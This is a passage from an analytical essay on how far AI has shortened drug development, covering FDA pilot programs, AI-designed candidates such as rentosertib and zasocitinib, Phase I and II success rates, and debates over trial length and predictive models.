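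The FDA's formal 30-day review can explain little of a 15-month difference. Mikhail blames unclear requirements, which lead companies to submit more data than necessary, followed by delays in ethics review, hospital contracts and enrollment.

In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot program to address some of these delays. It pairs drug companies with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The institutions advise on the application, and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole package (FDA, 2026). Companies had until 30 October to apply to the pilot, so there are no results yet.

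If the pilot were a complete success and cut American Phase I trials from 24 months to nine, a drug that now takes 108 months from final candidate to launch would take 93, a saving of 14%. The benefit could be larger for researchers who run a series of small early trials and use each to improve the next. But the pilot doesn't change Phases II and III, where companies spend most of their trial money.

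Other changes affect the end of the process. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers that promise selected drugs a review of one to two months instead of ten to twelve. The agency's 2026 decision to make one main trial the default could save a company the cost of a second. It would save less time, because companies often run the two in parallel, and many recent approvals had already relied on a single trial. In October the FDA added a framework for rare-disease drugs, which one analyst expects to leave investors with less of a "guessing game" (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

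None of these changes has yet measurably shortened drug development across the industry. The IQVIA Institute's figures for 2025 showed longer gaps between trials, but they cover a period before most of the changes took effect.

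## AI-designed drugs in human trials: rentosertib, zasocitinib and the failures

Companies that use AI to find drugs have mostly changed how candidates are proposed and kept the usual animal tests and trials, whereas RECOVERY tested existing drugs in a new way. If drug development is evaluation-bound, the companies' candidates should reach human trials sooner but not succeed in them much more often. The few results so far mostly fit that prediction.

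### What AI did for each drug

People usually call a drug AI-designed if machine learning played a large part in choosing its target or its molecule, though there is no agreed threshold. Chemists could already find a molecule that acts on a given target most of the time, but they were much worse at picking targets that matter in patients. Software that picked targets well would therefore be a bigger advance than software that found molecules.

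| Drug | Company | Disease | What the software did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Lung fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | In Phase III |
| Zasocitinib | Nimbus, then Takeda | Psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Under FDA review |
| GB-0895 | Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | In Phase III |
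| REC-994 | Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing molecule to the disease | Dropped after Phase II |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Chose the target | Failed in Phase II |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Chose the target | Stopped after an early trial |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Designed a molecule for a known target | Stopped during early trials |
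| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed a molecule for a known target | Dropped after Phase I |

Zasocitinib is the most disputed case. *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a 2026 review of treatments for bowel disease, calls it "AI-designed". Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, disagrees. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and he told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Companies rarely reject flattering labels, so his objection deserves some weight. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed greatly affects AI's record, because it is the only drug in the table that has succeeded in Phase III.

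As of AIAIAI.FYI's last check in mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-designed drug. Whether AI has contributed to an approval depends on what counts as a contribution. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The drug later reduced deaths in the RECOVERY trial, and the FDA approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. The software had identified a new use for a drug that Eli Lilly was already selling.

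### Rentosertib: a new target and a new molecule

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) scars the lungs, and about half of untreated patients die within two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico looked for a drug to treat IPF.

The company's target-finding software, PandaOmics, combined data on gene activity in patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. It then ranked genes by how promising they looked as targets. The researchers restricted the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that chemists know how to block, and filtered for novelty, and TNIK ranked first.

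Insilico had tested its method by training models on data from before a cutoff date and checking whether they predicted which targets drug companies pursued afterwards. This test measures how well the models predict the industry's interests, which are a poor proxy for what will help patients. A model that predicted the rush to target IGF-1R would have done very well, although all 16 of those drugs failed against cancer.

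TNIK was also a less surprising target than some accounts suggest, because earlier research had connected it to several pathways that drive scarring, and one TNIK inhibitor had already blocked a related process in lung cancer cells. But nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF.

A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme TNIK, whose structure researchers already knew. Chemists made some of these molecules and measured how strongly they blocked TNIK. The first rounds produced potent inhibitors, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly. Further rounds dealt with these problems and led to rentosertib about 18 months after the search for a target began.

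Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the company takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to naming a candidate, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. If a candidate then takes the usual 108 months to reach the market, the faster start shortens the whole process by 12–22%. That reduction is useful, but it is based on the company's own comparison.

Ren and colleagues then ran conventional animal tests. They injured the lungs of mice with bleomycin, a chemical that causes scarring, and treated them for two weeks. The higher doses of rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than 75%. Nintedanib, an existing IPF drug, did about as well in the same experiment, yet in patients it only slows the disease. The team also tested rentosertib in mice with a blocked ureter, which quickly scars the kidney. This model has much the same weakness as K-17's injured rats.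 AI had changed how Insilico chose the candidate, but these animal models predicted results in people no better than before.

### What 71 patients can show

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first trial of rentosertib in patients, a Phase IIa study in China. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, with about 18 in each group. Patients could stay on their usual drugs for the disease. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial as a study of safety and tolerability, and lists liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium among the less common side effects.

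Forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in those on placebo. This result attracted attention, and the rise is encouraging because the disease normally gets steadily worse.

The groups were too small for this to settle much. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives a 95% confidence interval for the placebo group's change that runs from a loss of 116 mL to a gain of 76 mL. If the results on the highest dose varied about as much, the interval for the difference between the two groups is

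119 ± 136 mL

or from about −17 to 254 mL. The drug could be far better than anything patients now have, or it could do nothing.

Testing three doses also gave the drug three chances to appear effective by luck. With groups this small, the best of three ineffective doses would on average appear about 40 mL better than it really was. This matters less here because the highest dose was the most likely to work.

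Twelve weeks is also very short for a disease that develops over years, and lung capacity is a surrogate endpoint. AJMC reports that the quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", though patients on the highest dose coughed less. The investigators asked for longer trials in a larger, more varied group of patients from around the world.

Insilico's Phase III trial meets part of that request. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company plans to enroll about 320 patients at 47 centers, all in China, and give them rentosertib or a placebo for a year. If the two groups are equal in size and results vary as much as they did in Phase IIa, the trial will have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of about 74 mL between the groups. Results will probably vary more over a full year, but if the drug works, its advantage over placebo should also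 have more time to grow.

The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, 37 months after the first dose. That is about twice as long as Insilico took to find the target and design the molecule.

A clear success for rentosertib would be the best evidence so far that software can pick a new target that matters in patients. Some doubt about TNIK would remain, because at higher concentrations in the laboratory the drug also blocked several other kinases that promote scarring. It could therefore work for reasons that have little to do with the software's choice of target.

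### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals inside immune cells. Nimbus designed it with software from Schrödinger, which had helped found Nimbus. The software simulates the movements of the atoms in a molecule, its target and the surrounding water to estimate how tightly the molecule binds. These simulations take a lot of computing, so Nimbus combined them with machine learning, which can estimate binding for many molecules from simulations of a limited number. The company assessed more than 13,000 compounds this way, according to AIAIAI.FYI. *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis* reports that Takeda acquired the drug in 2022.

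Nimbus already had clinical evidence that blocking TYK2 would help, because Bristol Myers Squibb had reported a successful Phase II trial of its own TYK2 inhibitor, deucravacitinib, in 2018. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold the drug since 2022. The company's chemists had started with ordinary high-throughput screening. *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration* explains how they made their molecules more selective by adding a small chemical group that fits into a gap in TYK2, where most related enzymes have something bulkier.

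Drugs that target TYK2 need to be selective because blocking its three close relatives, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, can disturb the blood and metabolism. In laboratory measurements, zasocitinib binds TYK2 about 1.3 million times more tightly than JAK1.

Takeda then ran two large Phase III trials against a placebo and apremilast, an older pill, and a third against deucravacitinib. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) gives the results of the first two, and Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports the third. The table shows the share of patients whose skin was completely clear after 16 weeks.

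| Trial | Patients | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Apremilast | Deucravacitinib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATITUDE PsO 3001 | 693 | 33.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% | |
| LATITUDE PsO 3002 | 1,108 | 25.2% | 1.1% | 4.3% | |
| LATITUDE Atlas | 606 | 36.5% | | | 13.9% |

In the first two trials, 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had reported an adverse event by week 16, compared with 46.9% on placebo and 50.5% on apremilast. Serious adverse events occurred in 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. The most common complaints were colds and other nose and throat infections, and acne.

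The comparison with deucravacitinib is the most informative because both drugs act on the same target. Patients did not know which drug they were taking, and Takeda (2026) reports that the trial ran in eight countries. The rate of complete skin clearance was 22.6 percentage points higher with zasocitinib (95% confidence interval about 16 to 29), which means one more patient had clear skin for every four or five who took it instead of deucravacitinib.

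In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, the trial's lead investigator, Stein Gold (2026), attributes zasocitinib's better results to its greater selectivity and longer action. Zasocitinib blocks the main inflammatory signal for more than 24 hours after a dose, compared with just under five hours for deucravacitinib.

Dose may explain some of zasocitinib's advantage over deucravacitinib. Patients took 30 mg of zasocitinib or the approved 6 mg dose of deucravacitinib. In zasocitinib's Phase II trial, 44% of patients on 5 mg had at least a 75% improvement, compared with 67% on 30 mg and 6% on placebo, so a smaller dose would probably have narrowed the gap. But high selectivity should allow a company to use a high dose safely, and in that case the advantage still comes from the molecule's design.

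The result is therefore good evidence about molecular design but very little evidence about whether AI can choose targets. Once blocking TYK2 was known to work in patients, binding and selectivity became much better proxies for a drug's benefit. In Scannell and Bosley's model, this is when a company gains most from screening more candidates. Psoriasis is also an easy disease to test drugs in, because doctors can see within 16 weeks whether the skin has cleared.

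It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the software. The second or third drug against a target often beats the first, because its designers know the target works and can study the earlier molecule's weaknesses. Nimbus had both advantages. A team using only conventional chemistry might also have produced something better than deucravacitinib, though perhaps more slowly.

The FDA accepted Takeda's application for zasocitinib for priority review in September 2026. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. The European Medicines Agency is also reviewing the drug. If the FDA approves zasocitinib on time, the approval will come more than six years after Nimbus identified the compound.

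### The drugs that companies dropped

The failures include several drugs for which AI had chosen the target or the disease. Recursion found one of them, REC-994, by using machine learning to compare images of diseased cells treated with many existing compounds. REC-994 made the cells look healthier in a dish, but that turned out to be a weak proxy for helping patients. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, attributes the drug's discontinuation to limited efficacy.

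BenevolentAI's eczema drug, BEN-2293, also failed for lack of efficacy. Patients tolerated the ointment well, but it reduced their itching and inflammation no more than a placebo did. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge's VRG50635 did not get beyond an early-stage trial in ALS.

If rentosertib counts as a tentative success, one of these four drugs has succeeded, which is about the industry's Phase II success rate without AI. Four programs are far too few to establish a success rate, and these four are well known partly because their companies promoted them heavily.

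The programs for Exscientia's two drugs ended without clearly showing whether the molecules themselves were at fault. EXS-21546 blocked the A2A receptor, which tumors can use to suppress the immune system. Exscientia stopped developing it after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this kind had limited effect. If the shared target was the problem, a better molecule would not have helped. Exscientia learned from its competitor's trial before running a large one of its own, but many of the companies developing IGF-1R inhibitors did not learn from their rivals in this way.

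DSP-1181 was one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter human trials. Its developers dropped it after Phase I even though it had a favorable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a 2025 review. The review notes that such decisions can also reflect competition or business strategy. DSP-1181 therefore counts as a Phase I success if "success" means a good trial result, but not if it means a move to Phase II.

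### Success rates for the whole group

The most widely cited count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 candidates that had entered trials since 2015. These included new molecules, vaccines, antibodies and old drugs with new uses. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the number that had succeeded in each phase. The table adds confidence intervals calculated from those numbers, along with the industry's pass rates for 2014–2023.

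| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% | 47% |
| II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | 28% |

The Phase I success rate is well above the industry's, and chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Phase I mostly tests the molecule and Phase II the target, so the usual interpretation, set out in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, is that AI has become good at designing molecules people can tolerate but has not made it easier to tell which targets matter.

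This claim may well be right, but ten Phase II results are hardly any evidence for its second half. If AI made no difference and the true success rate were 28%, a group of ten candidates would include four or more successes about 30% of the time. If AI had doubled the true rate to 56%, a group of ten would include four or fewer successes about 24% of the time. Researchers would need around 115 finished Phase II programs to have a good chance of telling a 40% success rate from 28%.

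The industry's Phase II success rate is also open to dispute. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical average at about 40%, which would leave AI with no advantage.

AI drugs may also pass Phase I more often because AI companies still run it as a simple safety check, as most of the industry did when more than 75% of programs passed. In that case, 75% would be the fairer comparison, and 24 candidates with that chance of passing would do as well as the AI group about one time in nine by luck. However, about half of the AI drugs' trials were in cancer, where candidates fail more often than average, so their Phase I success is more impressive than the raw comparison suggests.

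Familiar targets are another likely reason. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. Zasocitinib and GB-0895 fit that description. A fair test would compare each AI candidate with conventional candidates for the same target, as Takeda's trial did for one pair of drugs.

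Companies' decisions can also raise the Phase I success rate without improving the drugs. A small company whose value depends on its AI has a strong incentive to move a candidate into Phase II if the results allow it, much as AstraZeneca's teams did before 2010.

According to the same review, 67 of the 75 programs were still in trials in 2023, so the success rates are based on the candidates that produced results first. This could bias the rates in either direction, because a company may stop a harmful drug quickly but leave a disappointing one listed as active for years while it looks for a partner.

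Most of the researchers behind the count worked for the Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on AI to drug companies and so benefits from interest in the subject. They had to decide which companies and drugs to include, which could have introduced bias. But the unremarkable Phase II result does not obviously promote AI, and the small numbers are a bigger problem than any such bias.

Multiplying the two success rates gives a more optimistic estimate, suggesting that 35% of AI candidates would get through both phases, compared with about 13% for the industry. However, the estimate combines candidates at different stages, and it would have been a quarter lower if one of the four Phase II successes had failed.

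Later publications have added little to these numbers. IQVIA's figures for small companies also suggest that AI compounds have an advantage in Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI compounds progress through trials at about the same rate as others, but that too few have finished to be sure. Reviews from 2026 still rely on the ten Phase II results from the earlier count.

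Even a real advantage in Phase I would save less money than the higher pass rate suggests. In the earlier example, one approval took about 12 entrants and $490 million of trials. Raising the Phase I pass rate from 50% to 88% would reduce the entrants to about seven and the cost to about $410 million, a saving of one sixth. Each approval would still require six Phase II trials and two Phase III trials, because the candidates that reached Phase II would be no more likely to work.

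## Whether AI can loosen the limit: better candidates, better predictions or faster trials

Ten Phase II results are too few to show what better AI could do for drug development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to design drugs that work well enough to make trials much faster. Ruxandra Teslo, who helped found the Clinical Trial Abundance program, thinks better drugs will do little to speed up trials unless regulators and companies also change how trials are run.

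### A year per drug

Teslo was responding to Amodei's 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. She quotes Amodei as saying that trials would take one year, but in the transcript Patel says "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The misquotation doesn't undermine her reply, because Amodei also suggested about a year from start to finish for a drug in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

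Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to find out whether patients should take it. Very effective products move faster. For example, regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years if AI produced many products this effective at once and each needed only a few attempts.

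He also accepts that some delays would remain. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and studies of long-term outcomes in people can take decades.

Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success and the length of its trial are separate. A company with an excellent drug still has to find patients, treat them and wait for the outcome. She also doubts that AI can predict with near certainty whether a drug will work without much more data from people, since most current systems are trained on data from cells and animals. Collecting human data requires trials, so slow trials would also slow AI's improvement.

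Both want regulators to move faster. Amodei told Patel he worries that AI will discover drugs more quickly than the approval process can handle. They disagree mainly about how much of a trial's length is due to weak drugs, and some arithmetic can narrow that down.

### How much time a stronger drug saves

A trial of a drug like K-17 ends when enough patients have reached kidney failure to show a difference between the groups. With two equal groups, a 90% chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5% threshold for false positives, the standard formula is

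kidney failures needed = 42 ÷ (ln h)²

Here h is the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table assumes that 5% of patients on placebo reach kidney failure each year.

| Reduction in risk | Kidney failures needed | Patients, if followed for four years | Patients, if followed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 840 | 4,700 | 18,800 |
| 50% | 88 | 590 | 2,300 |
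| 80% | 16 | 140 | 540 |

Amodei is right that effect size matters a lot. If a drug halves the risk, researchers could confirm this in one year with half as many patients as they would need in a four-year trial of a drug that reduces the risk by a fifth.

But the one-year column applies only if the drug starts preventing kidney failure almost immediately. Otherwise the company has to wait, even if the drug is very effective.

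The COVID-19 vaccines were highly effective and their trials produced results quickly, but the trials were large. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people in its trial because only a small fraction of them would catch COVID-19 within a few months. In the placebo group, 162 people caught the disease, compared with eight in the vaccine group. The result came quickly because the virus was spreading fast and the vaccine took only weeks to work. An equally effective vaccine against a disease that takes ten years to develop would need a long trial.

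Small trials also miss rare harms. If 70 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 4%. To rule out a harm that affects one person in a thousand, about 3,000 people have to take the drug without anyone suffering it. Patients with a fatal disease may accept that uncertainty, but healthy people who would take a pill for decades probably shouldn't.

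Better drugs could therefore shorten trials a lot for infections and aggressive cancers, but much less for osteoporosis or dementia. Teslo expects investment to follow the faster trials, citing a study of cancer research which estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner increases research investment by 7–23%. If she is right, AI could widen the gap between diseases with quick outcomes and those with slow ones.

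### Which improvement matters most

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and the first four go on discovery. If AI made discovery instant, the whole process would be only

12 ÷ (12 − 4) = 1.5 times faster

Making discovery ten times faster would speed up drug development as a whole by a factor of 1.43, and speeding up discovery further could add very little.

A 2026 Perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, led by the Cambridge chemist Andreas Bender, compared the effects of equivalent improvements in speed, cost and probability of success across drug development. According to co-author Shaywitz, raising the success rate of clinical trials had the greatest effect, especially around Phase II. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a two-part review by Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021), had already ranked clinical success above speed and cost.

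The earlier example with twelve entrants per approval gives a similar result. The table shows how the number of programs and the cost of trials change when one pass rate improves.

| Change | Phase I entrants | Phase II entrants | Phase III entrants | Trial costs per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 6.2 | 1.9 | $490 million |
| Phase I pass rate from 50% to 60% | 10.3 | 6.2 | 1.9 | $460 million |
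| Phase I pass rate from 50% to 85% | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.9 | $410 million |
| Phase II pass rate from 30% to 40% | 9.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | $410 million |
| Phase III pass rate from 60% to 70% | 10.6 | 5.3 | 1.6 | $420 million |

AI-designed drugs have passed Phase I at about the rate in the third row. Even if the whole 35-point improvement is real, it saves no more than a 10-point improvement in Phase II would, because a higher Phase II pass rate reduces the number of trials needed in both phases.

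The ranking depends partly on whether improvements are compared in percentage points or in proportions. A gain of ten percentage points raises the Phase II pass rate by a third but the Phase III pass rate by only a sixth. If both rose by the same proportion, Phase III would come first in this example and Phase I would still come last.

Santoro (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI roughly doubles a candidate's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. This is consistent with the table, since raising the Phase I pass rate from 50% to 85% multiplies the likelihood of approval by 1.7. But the gain applies only to candidates that haven't yet been through Phase I.

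Cheaper discovery would save even less. The Century of Biology cites a report for the US government in which laboratory and animal work accounts for only 7% of out-of-pocket spending on a new drug. The share is about 30% for a small biotech company that plans to sell its drug to a larger company after Phase II. AI could therefore make such companies much more profitable and bring more money into early research without making finished drugs much cheaper, since the buyers would still have to pay for the late trials.

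### More and better molecules

AI has helped most with designing molecules. Santoro gives the example of Absci, which can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, while older methods screened libraries of millions. He also reports that Insilico spent only about $2.6 million to get from a target to a candidate ready for safety tests.

Daphne Koller, the head of insitro, thinks this progress does little to solve the hardest problem. Shaywitz explains that Koller divides the work into finding a mechanism that drives the disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to the right patients. AI has mostly helped with making the drug. According to insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, Koller argues that the field needs to understand disease instead of just building "better keys" for the "wrong locks".

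The industry's choice of targets fits her argument. Deep Phenotype cites a count by the consultancy L.E.K. of about 13,600 drug-target pairs in development in 2024. A quarter of them involved 37 targets, each with at least 50 drugs. The number of new targets entering development fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, although the number of active programs had nearly doubled since 2015. If AI mostly adds more molecules for those 37 targets, companies will repeat, at lower cost, what happened with the IGF-1R inhibitors.

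Yin, Fu and Wang (2025), in *Gaps between medical biology and AI drug discovery*, point out that some AI research treats a molecule's binding strength as its biological activity, although researchers measure the two in different experiments. A model trained this way may get better at designing molecules that bind tightly without getting better at designing drugs.

Better molecules could still help with more than binding. Many of the untried targets with genetic support are proteins that chemists don't know how to act on, and AI may make it possible to design drugs for some of them. A selective molecule also makes a failed trial more informative about the target. Both benefits would give the industry better ideas to test, but each idea would still need at least a Phase II trial.

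### Predicting what a drug will do in people

The industry has already become much better at predicting how the body will absorb and process a drug. In 1991, problems of this kind caused about 40% of failures. Deep Phenotype reports that this share had fallen to about 10% by 2000, after companies introduced fast laboratory tests for these properties. Failures due to lack of benefit did not become rarer. Chemists could quickly check whether a molecule survived contact with liver enzymes, but nobody had a comparable test of whether blocking a protein would slow Alzheimer's disease.

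Koller argues that AI can't work this out from existing knowledge because researchers haven't measured enough human biology. Protein folding, the usual counterexample, was an especially favorable problem. The same physics applies in every species, so AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, could learn from proteins across all of life. Alzheimer's is much more specific to people, and the two most widely used mouse models reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in patients.

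Researchers could fill part of this gap by changing genes in human cells and recording what happens. In *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, Greka (2026) sees predicting these results as the key to finding good targets sooner. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types, so testing every gene in every cell type would take around ten million experiments.

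Deep Phenotype estimates that existing data fall short of this by a factor of about a thousand, but the figures it cites suggest a much smaller gap. In 2026 the company Xaira released genome-wide data on 16 kinds of cells, up from two in 2025. If the 2026 data cover every gene in each kind of cell, they include about 310,000 combinations of gene and cell type, or 3% of the ten million. At that rate of growth, researchers could finish the single-gene experiments within a few years, though combinations of genes, drug doses and stages of disease would take far longer.

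This supports Amodei's objection to treating AI as just a tool for analyzing existing data. He expects AI to design experiments, direct laboratory robots and invent new ways to measure biology. Experiments on cells take days or weeks, and robots can run many at once, so AI could plausibly speed up such experiments a great deal.

Data on what drugs do inside living bodies are much harder to get. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano list about 16 million entries in a public database of compounds' biological activity, but only 1,036 drugs with information on whether they injure the liver and 627 compounds with data on gene activity in organs. These labels are also less reliable than the ones AI systems learn from in other fields, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, because a drug's effect on the liver depends on the dose, the patient's age and what else the patient takes.

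Data sets are also hard to combine. This Week in Cheminformatics, summarizing the 2026 Perspective, reports that four common data sets on how the body absorbs and processes drugs share only 0.1% of their compounds. A model trained on them has few examples of how the properties trade off within one molecule.

For these reasons the Perspective describes AI's clinical impact so far as "disappointingly limited" (quoted in Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*), despite more than $40 billion of venture capital this decade. That description is fair for the drugs tested so far, but many of the newer ones haven't had time to finish Phase II.

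#### Forecasting trial results

A more direct approach is to train AI to forecast which trials will succeed. Insilico reported in 2023 that its software, inClinico, had correctly predicted the outcomes of 79% of the finished Phase II trials for which the company had published predictions in advance. But only about 28% of programs pass Phase II, so always predicting failure would be right about 72% of the time.

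What matters to a company is which mistakes the software makes. Suppose it correctly identifies 79% of the successes and 79% of the failures. Of the candidates it recommends, the share that succeed would then be

(0.28 × 0.79) ÷ (0.28 × 0.79 + 0.72 × 0.21) ≈ 59%

This would double the Phase II pass rate, although the company would discard a fifth of its good drugs. But software that reached 79% accuracy mostly by predicting failure could be almost useless. The Perspective makes a similar distinction, which Shaywitz describes as validating a model versus validating a process. Two models can have the same overall accuracy even if one is good at finding the few compounds worth developing and the other is good at rejecting harmful ones. A fair test has to show that the model leads a team to better decisions.

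#### If trials only had to confirm

With a good enough predictor, most trials would only have to confirm what researchers already expected. They could then be smaller. Suppose a regulator wants to be 99% sure that a drug works, which means odds of 99 to 1. A typical candidate entering Phase III has a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1, so the trial has to multiply the odds by 66. If a trustworthy predictor put the chance at 95%, or 19 to 1, the trial would only have to multiply them by 5.2. The evidence from a trial grows roughly in proportion to the number of patients when measured on a logarithmic scale, so the second trial could be smaller by a factor of

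ln 5.2 ÷ ln 66 ≈ 0.4

A 60% reduction would be very valuable, but it would mainly save money. The trial would still have to last until the drug's benefits appeared and include enough patients to detect harms.

The regulator would also need a reason to trust the 95%. If the predictor's confident forecasts were right only 95% of the time, 59 correct forecasts in a row would occur just under 5% of the time. A company would need at least 59 straight successes to show convincingly that the true rate was above 95%, and more if any drug failed. The drugs would have to act on different targets, since 59 similar drugs would mostly test the same idea.

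The industry launches more than 59 new drugs a year, so it could run such a test. But the drugs in the test would need full-length trials, so the predictor's first proper evaluation would take about as long as developing a drug. After that, every company could benefit from smaller trials. Researchers could get an earlier indication by using the software to predict the results of old trials, as long as its training data didn't include papers that reveal those results.

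Training the predictor would require records that link, for each drug, what it did in human cells, how much of it reached the target in patients, who took it and at what dose, and what happened to them. The records would have to include failures, and the reasons for them where known. Minikel and colleagues count around 30,000 combinations of target and disease that companies have tested since 2000, but many of the details are in private archives, and companies often didn't measure whether the drug reached its target.

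Some of the necessary data doesn't exist, because finding out whether a drug was wrongly rejected means giving it to people. That could be ethical in small, early trials of safe molecules when the prediction is uncertain, but it would be hard to justify in large trials of drugs that everyone expects not to work. Teslo argues for more small, early trials, and these would also help improve AI by producing much of the missing data.

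### Faster trial operations

AI is already helping companies with the paperwork of trials. Formation Bio claims it can save up to half of a trial's time by speeding up tasks such as recruitment and regulatory filings (Perrigo, 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). The company doesn't shorten the time patients spend taking the drug.

A saving of half looks too high for a typical drug. In Deep Phenotype's timeline, trials take 80 months, and only 26 of those are spent on work other than treating and following patients, so eliminating all of that work would save about a third. Trials with a short treatment period could save half. Formation Bio has sold one drug to Sanofi, and another in which it held a minority stake went to Eli Lilly. The sales are evidence that large companies wanted the drugs, but not that the trials were unusually fast.

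Deep Phenotype estimates that AI could remove 40–60% of the 26 months, and 10–25% of the year of laboratory and animal work before the first human dose. Together, these savings would cut 12–19 months from the 108-month timeline, or 11–17%. The estimate rises to 15–23% if following patients takes a smaller share of the timeline than the newsletter assumes. In the 12-year example, instant discovery and a 17% cut in the remaining eight years would make the whole process 1.8 times faster.

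Even these savings may be hard to achieve. Average recruitment times rose from about 13 months in 2008–2011 to 18 months in 2016–2019, even though computers improved throughout. The investor Bijan Salehizadeh told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to help mostly with statistics and writing, and much less with opening hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. He may be too pessimistic if AI systems can do more of an office worker's job, but hospitals would still have to approve the trial and find staff to treat the patients.

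Shorter follow-up would save more, but it requires measurements that show early whether a drug is working. Koller hopes that a better understanding of disease will provide them. Amodei thinks a reliable marker of aging may be what matters most for extending human life, because otherwise each trial could take decades. Shaywitz worked on early markers at Merck and found that teams wanted a great deal of evidence before they would stop a drug because of one. Regulators want even more before they accept a marker as a trial's endpoint. AI may find promising markers quickly, but researchers still have to follow patients until the real outcome occurs to check them, as the history of HDL cholesterol shows.

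### Testing the procedure once

Regulators could also avoid some delay by evaluating the method that designs a treatment instead of every treatment it produces. Merck and Moderna have tested this approach in melanoma, a skin cancer. After surgeons remove a tumor, the companies read its DNA, and an algorithm selects up to 34 mutations that the patient's immune system might recognize. Moderna then makes an mRNA vaccine against those mutations. Each patient receives a different vaccine, along with Merck's cancer drug Keytruda.

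In 2026 the companies announced that their Phase III trial had met its goals. Patients who received the vaccine and Keytruda lived longer without the cancer returning or spreading to distant parts of the body. Primack and Rychlewski call the trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI in medicine, but consider it closer to making decisions for individual patients than to developing drugs. This makes it interesting for evaluation, because one trial tested hundreds of different products. If regulators approve the procedure, future patients can receive vaccines that nobody has tested in a trial.

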